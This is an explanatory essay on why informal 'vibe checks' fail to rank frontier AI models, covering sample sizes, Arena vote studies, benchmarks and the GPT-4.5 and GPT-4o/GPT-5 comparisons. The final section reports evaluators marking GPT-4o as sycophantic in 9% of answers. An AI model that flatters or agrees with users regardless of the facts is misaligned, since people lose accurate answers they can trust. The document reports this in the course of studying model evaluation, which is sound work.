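# Why informal impressions fail to rank the strongest AI models

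## What a vibe check is and what it is supposed to show

In a vibe check, someone informally judges an AI model by trying it on prompts of their own choosing and forming an impression of how good it is from its answers, without a fixed set of tasks or a scoring rule. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers release new versions several times a year, always with impressive test scores. Goedecke's *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* describes the vibe check as what most people turn to when they cannot rely on those scores.

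Some publications print vibe checks of new models. Every has a column of hands-on reviews called *Vibe Check*, and Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Meta Muse with 5 everyday prompts*, from September 2026, picks a winner from those five prompts. Software developers use the phrase for an even smaller test. Haldar's *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* applies it to a developer who runs a few inputs through an application and judges the output by eye.

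When one model was plainly weaker than another, a handful of prompts was enough to show it. But frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, all handle everyday requests well, so a person choosing between them may be judging something other than ability.

### The usual forms

Many people give every new model the same favorite test. Some tests are riddles, such as where a ball is after it goes into a box and the box goes into a pocket. Others are requests for a small creative work. The programmer Simon Willison asks each major model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code, so even a model that produces only text can try it. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) ranks this among the most famous informal benchmarks in AI, and Willison (2026) himself calls it "deeply unscientific". The management professor Ethan Mollick asks image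 and video models for an otter on a plane. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he also asks for one paragraph about a person who has 47 words left to speak in their life and is holding their newborn. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words, while GPT-5 kept count but overused metaphors. Anyone can verify the miscount, whereas the metaphors are a matter of taste, and a reader forming an overall impression will tend to blend the two.

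Other people test a model on their own work. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports programming for two days with a preview of Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on changes to 39 files. When the preview expired with jobs still unfinished, he went back to the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He could not say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models, though he did not conclude that they were equal.

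In a side-by-side test, a person gives two models the same prompt and compares their answers, usually knowing which model wrote each. The answers are hard to rank when each is better in a different respect. Goedecke asks, for example, which model is better at drawing a pelican on a bicycle if one puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and the other draws spokes on the wheels.

Finally, users develop a general feel for a model over weeks of use, which some enthusiasts call "big model smell". Mollick thinks people who have worked with enough models start to see differences that they recognize easily but struggle to describe. Goedecke is agnostic. He says humans may be able to sense capability this way, but that it would be very easy to fool oneself.

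### What is known about the people who do it

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the practice, defined "vibe-testing" for its survey respondents as informally evaluating a model through direct interaction, using one's own prompts or tasks to judge how it performs in practice. The paper's formal definition also specifies that the evaluator adapts both the test and the criteria for judging the answer. Two people who disagree after vibe-checking the same model may therefore have given it different tasks or wanted different things from the same answer, without either of them misjudging it.

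The team recruited 51 volunteers for the survey through social media such as X and Reddit. Nearly all were technical (47% called themselves AI or machine-learning experts), and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested a model. The most common method was trying tasks from their own work (73%), followed by comparing the outputs of different models (65%). About half checked tone, style or personality.

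Respondents' testing was not very systematic. Half improvised their prompts each time, 10% had a consistent set, and about 18% always used a "golden prompt". Only 39% said they typically rerun a prompt to see whether the answer holds up, although a model's answers vary from run to run.

In the survey, 86% of those who answered the question (38 of 44) said they had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores suggested. The question asked whether this had *ever* happened, and people who try every new release have had many chances to say yes. The answer also doesn't show whether the test or the person was wrong. When the same group rated how closely their impressions match published results in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, 64% chose 4 or 5 and nobody chose 1 or 7. Overall, respondents saw moderate agreement with some memorable exceptions.

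Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. They searched for the names of models together with words such as "vs", "feels" and "vibes". They kept reports that described at least one concrete test and a qualitative judgement, and dropped those that discussed only benchmark scores. Two language models, which the researchers had chosen by vibe-testing, extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results. From this material and the survey, they identified seven things that people vary when they set a test, such as how vague the request is, and eleven that they consider when they compare answers. The eleven include correctness, clarity, tone, how tiring the answer is to read, and whether the model feels human.

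A sample this small and self-selected is good evidence that vibe checks exist and of the forms they take. It cannot show how common they are among the hundreds of millions of chatbot users, because people who volunteer for a questionnaire on vibe-testing are more likely than most to do it. The 40 reports also cannot show how often reviewers rely on subjective language, because the team searched for that language. Nobody compared the verdicts in the survey or the reports with an independent measure of which model was better, so this part of the paper leaves open whether vibe checks are accurate. The team does go on to build an automated version of the practice.

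### Benchmarks, blind comparisons and arenas

The main formal alternative to a vibe check is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test many models. Some benchmarks are quizzes, such as the popular MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on facts like the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*. Others, such as Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, imitate professional work in fields like finance and software. In Vals AI's index of 6 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 63.1%.

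In a blind comparison, the judge sees two answers without knowing which model wrote which. This removes the influence of the model's name but not of its writing style. For GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic projects from several professions, experts graded work by models and by human professionals without knowing who had produced it, and spent more than an hour on each question.

An arena lets the public compare models blind. On the website Arena, a user types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical model computes the public ranking using only votes that users cast while the models are anonymous. Haldar describes this general kind of human evaluation as vibe checks outsourced to many people at scale. It closely resembles a vibe check because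 each voter still chooses the prompt and decides what counts as a good answer.

### Three meanings of "better"

People who argue about which model is better often mean different things by "better". *Capability* is what a model can get right or complete, measured by outcomes that do not depend on whether anyone likes the answer. *Preference* is which of two answers a person chooses, for whatever reason. *Fit* is how well a model suits one person's tasks, habits and tastes.

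The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed how capability, preference and fit can differ. OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which had stronger evidence of capability. At its highest reasoning setting, it ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which averaged several benchmark scores. Yet some paying customers wanted the older GPT-4o back, and OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons. They liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, which is a matter of preference, and they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, which is a matter of fit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also distinguishes users who had lost a workflow from users who felt that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then withdrew it again in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

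Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 at its lowest setting ranked below the older GPT-4.1, and that most users could not tell which setting they were getting. Some of those who found GPT-5 disappointing may have been right about the answers they received.

A similar split followed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering, so a programmer might well be better off with a different model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

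*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 128,000 votes from Arena to estimate how tastes vary, then simulates users with those tastes choosing among ten models. For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the one that was best for the average user. When each user received the answer that suited them best on each prompt, the answers came from models that were less capable on average, scoring 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the widest appeal. The users were simulated and the models date from 2025, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the result.

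### The argument against vibe checks

The case that informal impressions cannot rank the strongest models rests on four premises.

1. One person makes too few comparisons to detect a small difference between two models.
2. Ordinary prompts seldom reach the tasks on which strong models differ.
3. When a prompt does reach such a task, the person often cannot tell which answer is right.
4. What the person does notice, such as style and reputation, can vary independently of capability.

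The conclusion is that impressions are a poor guide to which of two strong models is more capable.

Running a few hundred more prompts would fix the small sample, but not the other problems with a vibe check. More easy prompts would mostly produce more pairs of good answers, which don't help rank the models, and more hard prompts don't help a reader who can't grade the answers. Style is a worse problem because repetition doesn't average it out. A reader who likes long answers will favor them every time and grow more confident in the resulting ranking.

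Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of answers in the Arena data out of 10. They estimate that, other things being equal, a user with average tastes picks an answer that scores 10 over one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, and picks the longer of two answers 60% of the time when their lengths differ by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in length).

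The argument could fail in two places. First, style might correlate with capability, in which case a reader could judge capability by style, so the fourth premise needs evidence and not just plausibility. Second, many tasks might be hard enough to separate strong models but still easy for the user to check. For example, a user doesn't need to be an expert to see that a program crashes. If most people's work contained many such tasks, a vibe check on real work would be a fair test of capability, but we would need data to know how many it contains.

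This argument does not apply to preference. A person who finds GPT-4o warmer than GPT-5 is not making an error that a benchmark could correct. Impressions are also a natural way to judge fit, and OpenAI's *Model release notes* concede that tone, relevance and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks. The argument still partly applies to fit, because a model that answers someone's tax questions wrongly does not suit that person, however pleasant it is to use. And most people who vibe-check models are trying to judge more than pleasantness. When Itzhak and colleagues asked their respondents what mattered most in a model's answers, 92% chose correctness, compared with 59% for clarity and 33% for tone.

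## How many comparisons it takes to detect a small difference

Comparing two models is a lot like tossing a biased coin. Suppose a user gives both models the same prompt, reads the answers blind and picks one. If one model's win rate is 57%, each comparison is a toss of a coin that lands heads 57% of the time. The user never sees the 57%, only a run of heads and tails, and has to work out from it whether the coin is biased and which way. (In this section the "better" model is simply the one with the higher win rate. Whether it is also more capable is a separate matter.)

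If you toss a fair coin ten times, one side will lead by 7–3 or more about a third of the time, so a short run of comparisons between two equally good models will often seem to show a clear winner. Statisticians call this mistake a false alarm, and by convention they accept a 5% risk of one. The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and the usual target is 80%.

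*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one chatbot to another. A test on 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test on 25 people does so only about 30% of the time.

Five prompts cannot meet the 5% standard. If the models are equal, one of them will still win all five prompts once in 16 tries on average, a false-alarm rate of just over 6%.

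### The numbers for different win rates

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, has a formula for factories that want to know whether their rate of defective products has changed. It works just as well for win rates. For a test against 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it becomes:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here n is the number of comparisons and p is the true win rate. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The standard deviation of a single toss is 0.5 for a fair coin and √(p(1−p)) for the biased one.

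For a win rate of 57%, the formula gives about 400 comparisons. If a fair coin is tossed 400 times, it will land heads between about 180 and 220 times in 95 runs out of 100, so the user needs about 220 wins to rule out luck. The better model will win 228 on average, but its total varies too, and it will fall short of 220 about one time in five, which is the 20% risk of a miss.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Chance that the better model wins most of 5 prompts | Chance that it wins most of 25 prompts |
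|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | about 2,200 | 56% | 62% |
| 57% | about 400 | 63% | 76% |
| 60% | about 190 | 68% | 85% |
| 73% | about 35 | 87% | 99% |

Fradkin and colleagues estimated the rates of 53%, 57% and 73% from Arena votes, for differences ranging from slight to glaring. An afternoon of testing is enough to detect the difference at 73%. At 53%, testing five prompts is barely better than guessing, and a user who tried 20 prompts every working day would need more than five months to detect the difference.

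The number of comparisons needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the win rate's margin over 50%, so halving the margin quadruples the number needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses 2.63 instead of 2 for 90% power. Both formulas count only decisive comparisons. In Fradkin and colleagues' Arena sample, about a third of votes were for a tie or "both bad", so at that rate 400 decisive votes would take nearly 600 prompts.

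Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. In the median pair, one model won 82% of the time, a difference that 26 votes would have been enough to detect. Only six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. The number of votes needed is therefore no obstacle to telling most of these pairs apart. Lee suspects that lopsided pairs are overrepresented because they attract more votes. Close pairs were more common on BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them, and 41% of pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%.

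### What small samples do to the result

A small test can also produce a statistically significant result that is wrong. With 20 comparisons, a model needs at least 15 wins to be significantly better at the 5% level. A model with a true win rate of 53% will reach 15 wins about 4% of the time, and its weaker opponent will do so about 1% of the time. So in roughly one in five tests with a "significant" winner, the winner is the weaker model. All of these tests also exaggerate the gap, since a winner has to score at least 75%. Card and colleagues warn of both errors. People tend to publish striking results and forget inconclusive ones, so online reports of a dramatic difference may well come disproportionately from chance results.

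Professional researchers have the same problem. Card and colleagues looked at 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology and found that 69% used 100 or fewer test items. The most common design, with 100 items and three raters for each, had too little statistical power to reliably detect a difference unless one system led by about a fifth of the rating scale. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that unbiased human judges can still pick the wrong system because their verdicts vary so much, so a slightly biased automatic score can be right more often.

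Someone choosing a chatbot doesn't need 95% confidence. If the win rate is 57%, picking the model that won three of five prompts is better than picking at random, and a wrong choice does little harm because the other model's answers are nearly as popular. These are good reasons to use an informal test to choose a model, but much weaker reasons to announce that one model is better than another.

Heavy users also see far more than five answers, but they usually work with one model for a while and then switch, which is a less efficient test than comparing answers side by side. For this kind of design, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculates that it takes 796 observations per group to tell a rate of 50% in one group from 57% in another. A user who was satisfied with 50% of one model's answers and 57% of another's would therefore need 796 answers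 from each model to detect the difference. That would take 53 days at 30 tasks a day, and the user would have to keep count of the satisfactory answers.

### Rare failures

Two strong models may both complete nearly every task correctly and differ only in how often they fail. Suppose one fails 1% of tasks and the other 2%. Someone who tries 20 tasks on each has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures (0.99²⁰ × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.55). There is about a 28% chance that the worse model fails more often in the test, and a 13% chance that the better one does. When the test shows a difference, it therefore favors the worse model almost a third of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,300 tasks per model.

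A record with no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule for surgeons: if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. A model that completes 100 tasks without an error could therefore have a failure rate as high as 3%. To rule out a rate above 2%, a user would need about 150 tasks without a failure, and would have to notice any failure that occurred.

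Failures may not be spread evenly, however. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, yet one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. The failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

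Kim and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the testing needed. Their method draws more and more test questions from areas where a model has already failed, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing for an equally precise estimate.

A user who knows where models tend to fail can learn more from a few well-aimed prompts than from hundreds of ordinary ones. But the weak spots in the study differed from model to model, so a prompt that exposes one model's weakness may miss another's. The user also can't turn the results into an overall failure rate without knowing how often such prompts come up in normal work.

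### Just noticeable differences

Psychologists who study perception define a *just noticeable difference* as the smallest change in something, such as the brightness of a light, that a person detects at least half the time. One way to measure it is the *two-alternative forced choice*, in which a person must pick one of two options, even if they feel they are guessing. Someone who detects the difference in half the trials and guesses in the rest will be right 75% of the time.

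A judge who sees which answer is better in 14% of pairs and tosses a coin for the other 86% would produce a 57% win rate. For a 53% win rate, the judge would see the better answer in only 6% of pairs. For a 73% win rate, which is nearly one just noticeable difference, the judge would see it in 46%.

A blind comparison is a forced choice, at least if the judge can't declare a tie, so the statistics of forced-choice experiments apply well. The psychology applies less well, because an experimenter can measure a light's brightness with an instrument and show the same two lights repeatedly, whereas capability has no agreed unit and every prompt is different.

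A win rate can also be low because people see the difference but disagree about which answer they prefer. A table is easy to notice, for example, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that adding one to an answer gives it a win rate of 54% with an average user, and that 42% of users prefer the answer without it.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) studies the related question of how far apart two machine translation systems must be on an automatic score before humans notice which is better. Anyone can compute such a score, but the threshold depends on which score is used, so it does not provide a general unit of quality.

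### The format of the test matters

The number of comparisons needed also depends on how judges compare the models. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five judging formats on versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI lab. They chose these models, which are primitive by today's standards, because they were similar enough to be hard to rank.

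They compared the main chatbot, which had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with three others. One was the same model without a minimum answer length, so its answers were shorter. Another had only 90 million parameters. The last was the same size as the main model but had no special training in conversation. In some formats, paid workers chose between two chatbots, either after every turn or after reading two whole conversations. In others, they rated one chatbot at a time, and the team later resampled the ratings to work out how often the main model would have come out ahead. These are its win rates when the question was which chatbot people preferred:

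| Format | Against the version with shorter answers | Against the smaller model | Against the model without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two conversations that chatbots had with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate one chatbot at every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
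| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No format was best throughout. Seeing answers side by side made a difference in length obvious, and choosing between replies at every turn exposed the model that gave nonsensical ones. None of the formats separated the large model from the small one by much, even though the large model was 30 times the size.

The percentages for some formats are inflated because the team chose the scoring rules that separated the models most. In the turn-by-turn formats, it ignored the opening turns and scored each whole conversation as a win or loss. Counting every choice equally lowers the 93% in the table to 80%. A high win rate also doesn't prove that a format is a better test. The formats most sensitive to length were measuring a preference for longer answers, and the two models in that comparison were otherwise identical.

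Two findings suggest that first impressions are unreliable. When workers chose between the opening replies of the large and small models, they preferred the large one only 26% of the time, possibly because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Ratings of single chatbots also depended heavily on the day the team collected them, so the team had to test all four models at the same time. A user who tries models on different days doesn't control for this effect.

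### Can a skilled observer get by with fewer?

In the coin model, each comparison shows only which side won. A skilled user sees much more. A programmer who reads a model's code can tell whether it addresses the right problem, whether it handles unusual cases and whether the model tested it. Ten answers read this closely may seem to be worth hundreds of votes.

A few attempts are enough to show which model is better at a task if one can do it almost every time and the other almost never can. If the 57% win rate is low because ordinary judges misread the answers, an expert who misreads fewer of them will see a higher win rate and need fewer prompts.

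But close reading can't remove the differences between prompts. One model may be better at tax questions and the other at poems, and a user who happens to ask about tax will see a real lead that doesn't hold in general. If s² is the variance of the true lead from prompt to prompt, and e² is the variance from everything else, then the average lead over n prompts has a variance of:

(s² + e²) / n

A better reader reduces e². Running each prompt several times also reduces it, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Only using more prompts reduces the part that comes from s².

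Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. He imagines two models that get 50 and 52 questions right on a test of 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model always gave the same answers, the two-point lead would mean little, because a different 100 questions could easily reverse it. On real benchmarks, Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually matters more than the choice of questions, so rerunning prompts is well worth doing.

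A single answer is weak evidence about the model that gave it. In Fradkin and colleagues' accuracy scores, differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variation. The rest was variation among answers from the same model, some of it probably due to scoring errors.

We estimate roughly that richer observation could reduce the number of prompts needed by at most 40%. This assumes that the stronger model's lead varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and that an ideal observer measures its exact size each time instead of just naming a winner. The number of prompts needed then falls from about 400 to about 250 for a lead that produces a 57% win rate, and from about 2,200 to about 1,400 for one that produces 53%. The reduction is useful, but even the lower numbers are far more than anyone tries in a vibe check.

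A long project doesn't provide many independent comparisons either. When Willison had a model change 39 files in one project, the changes were probably good or bad for some of the same reasons. Lee gives the standard formula for such cases. If the correlation between the files were just 0.1, all 39 would carry about as much information as eight independent tasks, and adding more files from the same project could never raise that above ten.

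## What people can tell apart in blind comparisons

When people judge real models blind, win rates are mostly modest, often between 50% and 65% even for models that are far apart on benchmarks. People may fail to see which answer is better, or the models may answer most prompts equally well. We can't tell which from the win rate alone. We also need pairs of answers and an independent measure of which one is more accurate.

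### How much accuracy affects a vote

Fradkin and colleagues have very many such pairs in their Arena data, which covers 128,317 votes on 105 models. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the answers for accuracy, with instructions to ignore style and length. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is right and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. If a prompt had nothing to check, such as a request for a poem, GLM 5.2 graded the answer's consistency and whether it followed the instructions.

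Accurate answers may also differ from inaccurate ones in length or formatting, so the team used a statistical model to separate the effects. It gives each answer a value, V, which adds up contributions from the accuracy score, from thirteen features of style and tone, and from the model that wrote the answer. If a user picks one of the two answers, the chance that they pick A over B depends on the difference in value:

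P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

The team estimated the contributions that best fit the votes. For a user with average tastes, an answer that scores 7 is worth 0.29 less than one that scores 10, which produces the 57% win rate mentioned earlier. An answer that scores 3 is worth a further 1.0 less, so a 7 beats a 3 in 73% of comparisons. Both figures assume that the two answers are otherwise identical. The same estimates imply these win rates for a perfect answer:

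| Score of the other answer | Win rate of the perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 8 | 56% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Users nearly always reject a badly wrong answer, but small errors have little effect on their votes. This matters for strong models because most of their errors are small. About 65% of the answers in the data already scored 8 or more, so a better model often just replaces a nearly perfect answer with a perfect one.

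Suppose one model makes a minor error in 20% of its answers and another does so in 40%. Answers with an error score a 7, and all the others are perfect. The second model makes twice as many errors, but the first will win only about 51.4% of comparisons, and detecting the difference would take roughly 10,000 comparisons. If the errors were serious enough to lower the score to 3, the better model would win almost 56% of the time, and about 600 comparisons would be enough.

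The raw votes show a similar pattern. When two answers had different accuracy scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10), it won 64% of the time.

The accuracy scores are less reliable because a language model, GLM 5.2, produced them. When it gives the worse answer a higher score, a user who voted for the better one is counted as wrong, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. As a check, Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade 1,400 of the pairs. The two models often disagreed about middling answers, but when both gave the two answers in a pair different scores, they agreed on which was more accurate 84% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally common, each is right about 91% of the time on such pairs, and a rough correction raises the 58% to only about 60%. If they tend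 to make the same mistakes, the true figure could be higher.

### From better answers to better models

A user who spots the better answer may still be voting for the weaker model. Differences between models explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. A typical model's average is about 0.9 points from the overall mean, while individual answers from the same model typically vary by about 2.9 points. Some of that variation comes from the prompts, which can be easy or hard for both models, but some is chance. When nine models answered 497 prompts five times each, chance variation between a model's answers to the same prompt changed the answers' value to the average user about as much as the model's particular strengths and weaknesses did.

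Fradkin and colleagues also compared the votes with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index. After adjusting for the accuracy and style of the answers, a model with ten more points on the index had a win rate of 53%. Those adjustments remove two of the main ways a more capable model could win votes. Without them, the win rate was about 56%. At that rate, a model with 63 points, near the top of the sample, would beat one with 25 points, near the bottom, about 72% of the time. Blind votes therefore contain some information about capability, but a single vote between two models with similar scores contains very little.

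The average user may also be a poor guide to individuals. In the main analysis, 16% of users give no weight to accuracy at all. An alternative version, which fits the votes somewhat better, divides users into three groups:

- 35% almost ignore accuracy.
- 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight.
- 17% give it more than five times the average weight.

If errors had the same effect in this version as in the main one, users in the last group would choose a 10 over a 7 about 82% of the time. So the 57% could be an average over many people who hardly respond to small errors and a minority who respond strongly. But the team treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so the 17% might be discerning people or ordinary people who happened to get a prompt where the error was easy to see.

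The votes are from mid-2024 and mid-2025, and today's models are much better. On the same prompts, they would presumably make fewer serious errors, so even more comparisons would be between a good answer and a slightly better one. But people also give better models harder work, where serious errors may still be common.

### GPT-4.5 and its predecessors

Two blind comparisons of GPT‑4.5 with older models, both from February 2025, gave opposite results. In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), human testers preferred GPT‑4.5 to GPT‑4o on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three categories. OpenAI did not report the number of testers or queries.

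These win rates look low beside the benchmark results in the same announcement. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. It scored 62.5% to GPT-4o's 38.2% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 36.7% to 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

However, even a perfect judge would produce a modest win rate from gaps like these. Imagine someone who always recognizes a correct answer and tosses a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the models' accuracy rates are p₁ and p₂, the first model's win rate is:

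50% + (p₁ − p₂) / 2

That gives GPT-4.5 win rates of 59%, 62% and 64% on the three benchmarks. OpenAI's testers preferred it at close to those rates on their own queries, so their verdicts aren't evidence that they were bad at telling the models apart. The Arena accuracy scores are better evidence of how well people do this, because a perfect judge who cares only about accuracy would pick the more accurate answer every time there is one, and Arena users fell well short of that.

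Earlier generations of models also produced modest win rates. The commentator Nathan Labenz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, recalled that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only 70% to 30%. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, remembered a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In a post quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, he says that such prompts "definitely existed" but that clear-cut examples were hard to find.

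Karpathy ran the other blind comparison as a series of polls on X on the day of GPT-4.5's release. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces his post explaining the design. He expected GPT-4.5 to be better at creativity, humor and general understanding, but not at mathematics or code, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. He therefore picked five amusing prompts to test for the improvements he expected. For each prompt, he posted an image of one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, without saying which was which, and asked people to vote for the better one. He planned to reveal the models' names after eight hours.

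*GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, gives the results:

| Prompt | Share of votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| An exchange in which GPT-4.5 roasts GPT-4 and GPT-4 replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticizing OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre that blends cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

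GPT-4, the older model, won four of the five polls. The article does not give the number of votes, but even with only 100 votes in a poll, a 65% to 35% split would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Voters probably preferred GPT-4's answers on those prompts.

The poll covered only five prompts, with one answer from each model, so it doesn't show that the crowd generally preferred GPT-4. More voters would only measure preferences among those ten answers more precisely. If a crowd preferred GPT-4.5's answers on 57% of all prompts, GPT-4.5 would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. OpenAI's testers also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and on a much wider range of queries than comic writing. So the two results are compatible.

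In the same week, GPT-4.5 clearly outperformed GPT-4o on a test with checkable answers. According to Kowatek, the cloud storage company Box had both models extract 17,000 fields from more than 510 legal contracts, and GPT-4.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher. Box was about to offer GPT-4.5 to its customers, so it had a reason to publicize a good result. Still, GPT-4.5 could easily be better at reading contracts without being better at jokes.

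### The dispute over taste

The poll surprised Karpathy, who thought GPT-4.5 was better in subtle ways, such as tone and cadence. TBPN Digest's *gpt 45 reviewed 10x more compute but is the improvement worth it* (2025) reports that he preferred its answer on all five prompts and attributed his disagreement with the voters to "high taste".

Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, also argued that ranking models by the quality of their writing requires people to recognize good writing, and that many people can't. Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "stark and obvious". On this view, most voters in the poll failed to recognize the better poem.

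Some people plausibly judge writing better than others, and the crowd's preference doesn't establish which poem is better. But Karpathy's preferences are weak evidence for his side, because he had used GPT-4.5 for several days, had chosen the prompts himself, and was not judging the answers blind. If someone without that knowledge had picked GPT-4.5 all five times, the result would be stronger evidence, since a person who guesses would do that only about once in 32 tries. Even then, it would show that the person could tell the models apart, but not that GPT-4.5's writing was better.

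Mowshowitz thinks GPT-4.5 has better taste than other models, but he preferred its answer in only two of the five pairs when he went through them without trying to work out which model had written which. In the other three, he thought both answers were bad and picked the one that seemed slightly less bad, which was GPT-4's. He then asked Claude to guess which model wrote each answer, predict the public's choices and say which answers were better. Its responses seemed more or less random on all three tasks. Both results count against the theory that people with taste can see the difference, though one heavy user and one language model aren't enough to refute it.

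Mowshowitz also points out a risk of circularity. If good taste means preferring what people with taste prefer, then no vote can count against a model that those people like. To avoid this, the claim needs a test it could fail. For example, people chosen in advance for their taste could judge new pairs blind, without talking to each other. If they agreed much more often than ordinary voters do, that would be good evidence that they were responding to something in the writing. It would be evidence of capability only if their favorites also did better on tasks with a right answer.

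Karpathy himself was more cautious. He wrote that he had turned to vibe checks because he no longer trusted the available benchmarks, but now feared the vibe checks were misleading, partly because of confirmation bias and small samples. "I don't really know how good these models are right now," he added.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI labs, tested whether people preferred the old model's personality. Its 490 paid evaluators spent a total of 750 hours on 850 conversations. For each prompt they wrote, the evaluators read answers from both models, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. They then rated each answer on qualities such as tone, length and emotional intelligence, explained their ratings, and said which answer was better overall.

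Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI calls this preference slight in one place and clear in another, and "slight" is more accurate. The percentages correspond to about 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5. If the conversations are independent, two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so the result could be due to chance.

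The evaluators could still tell the models apart in other ways. They marked 9% of GPT-4o's answers as sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter or agree with the user, compared with 2% of GPT-5's. With 850 conversations, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also found GPT-4o less robotic and GPT-5 better at asking follow-up questions.

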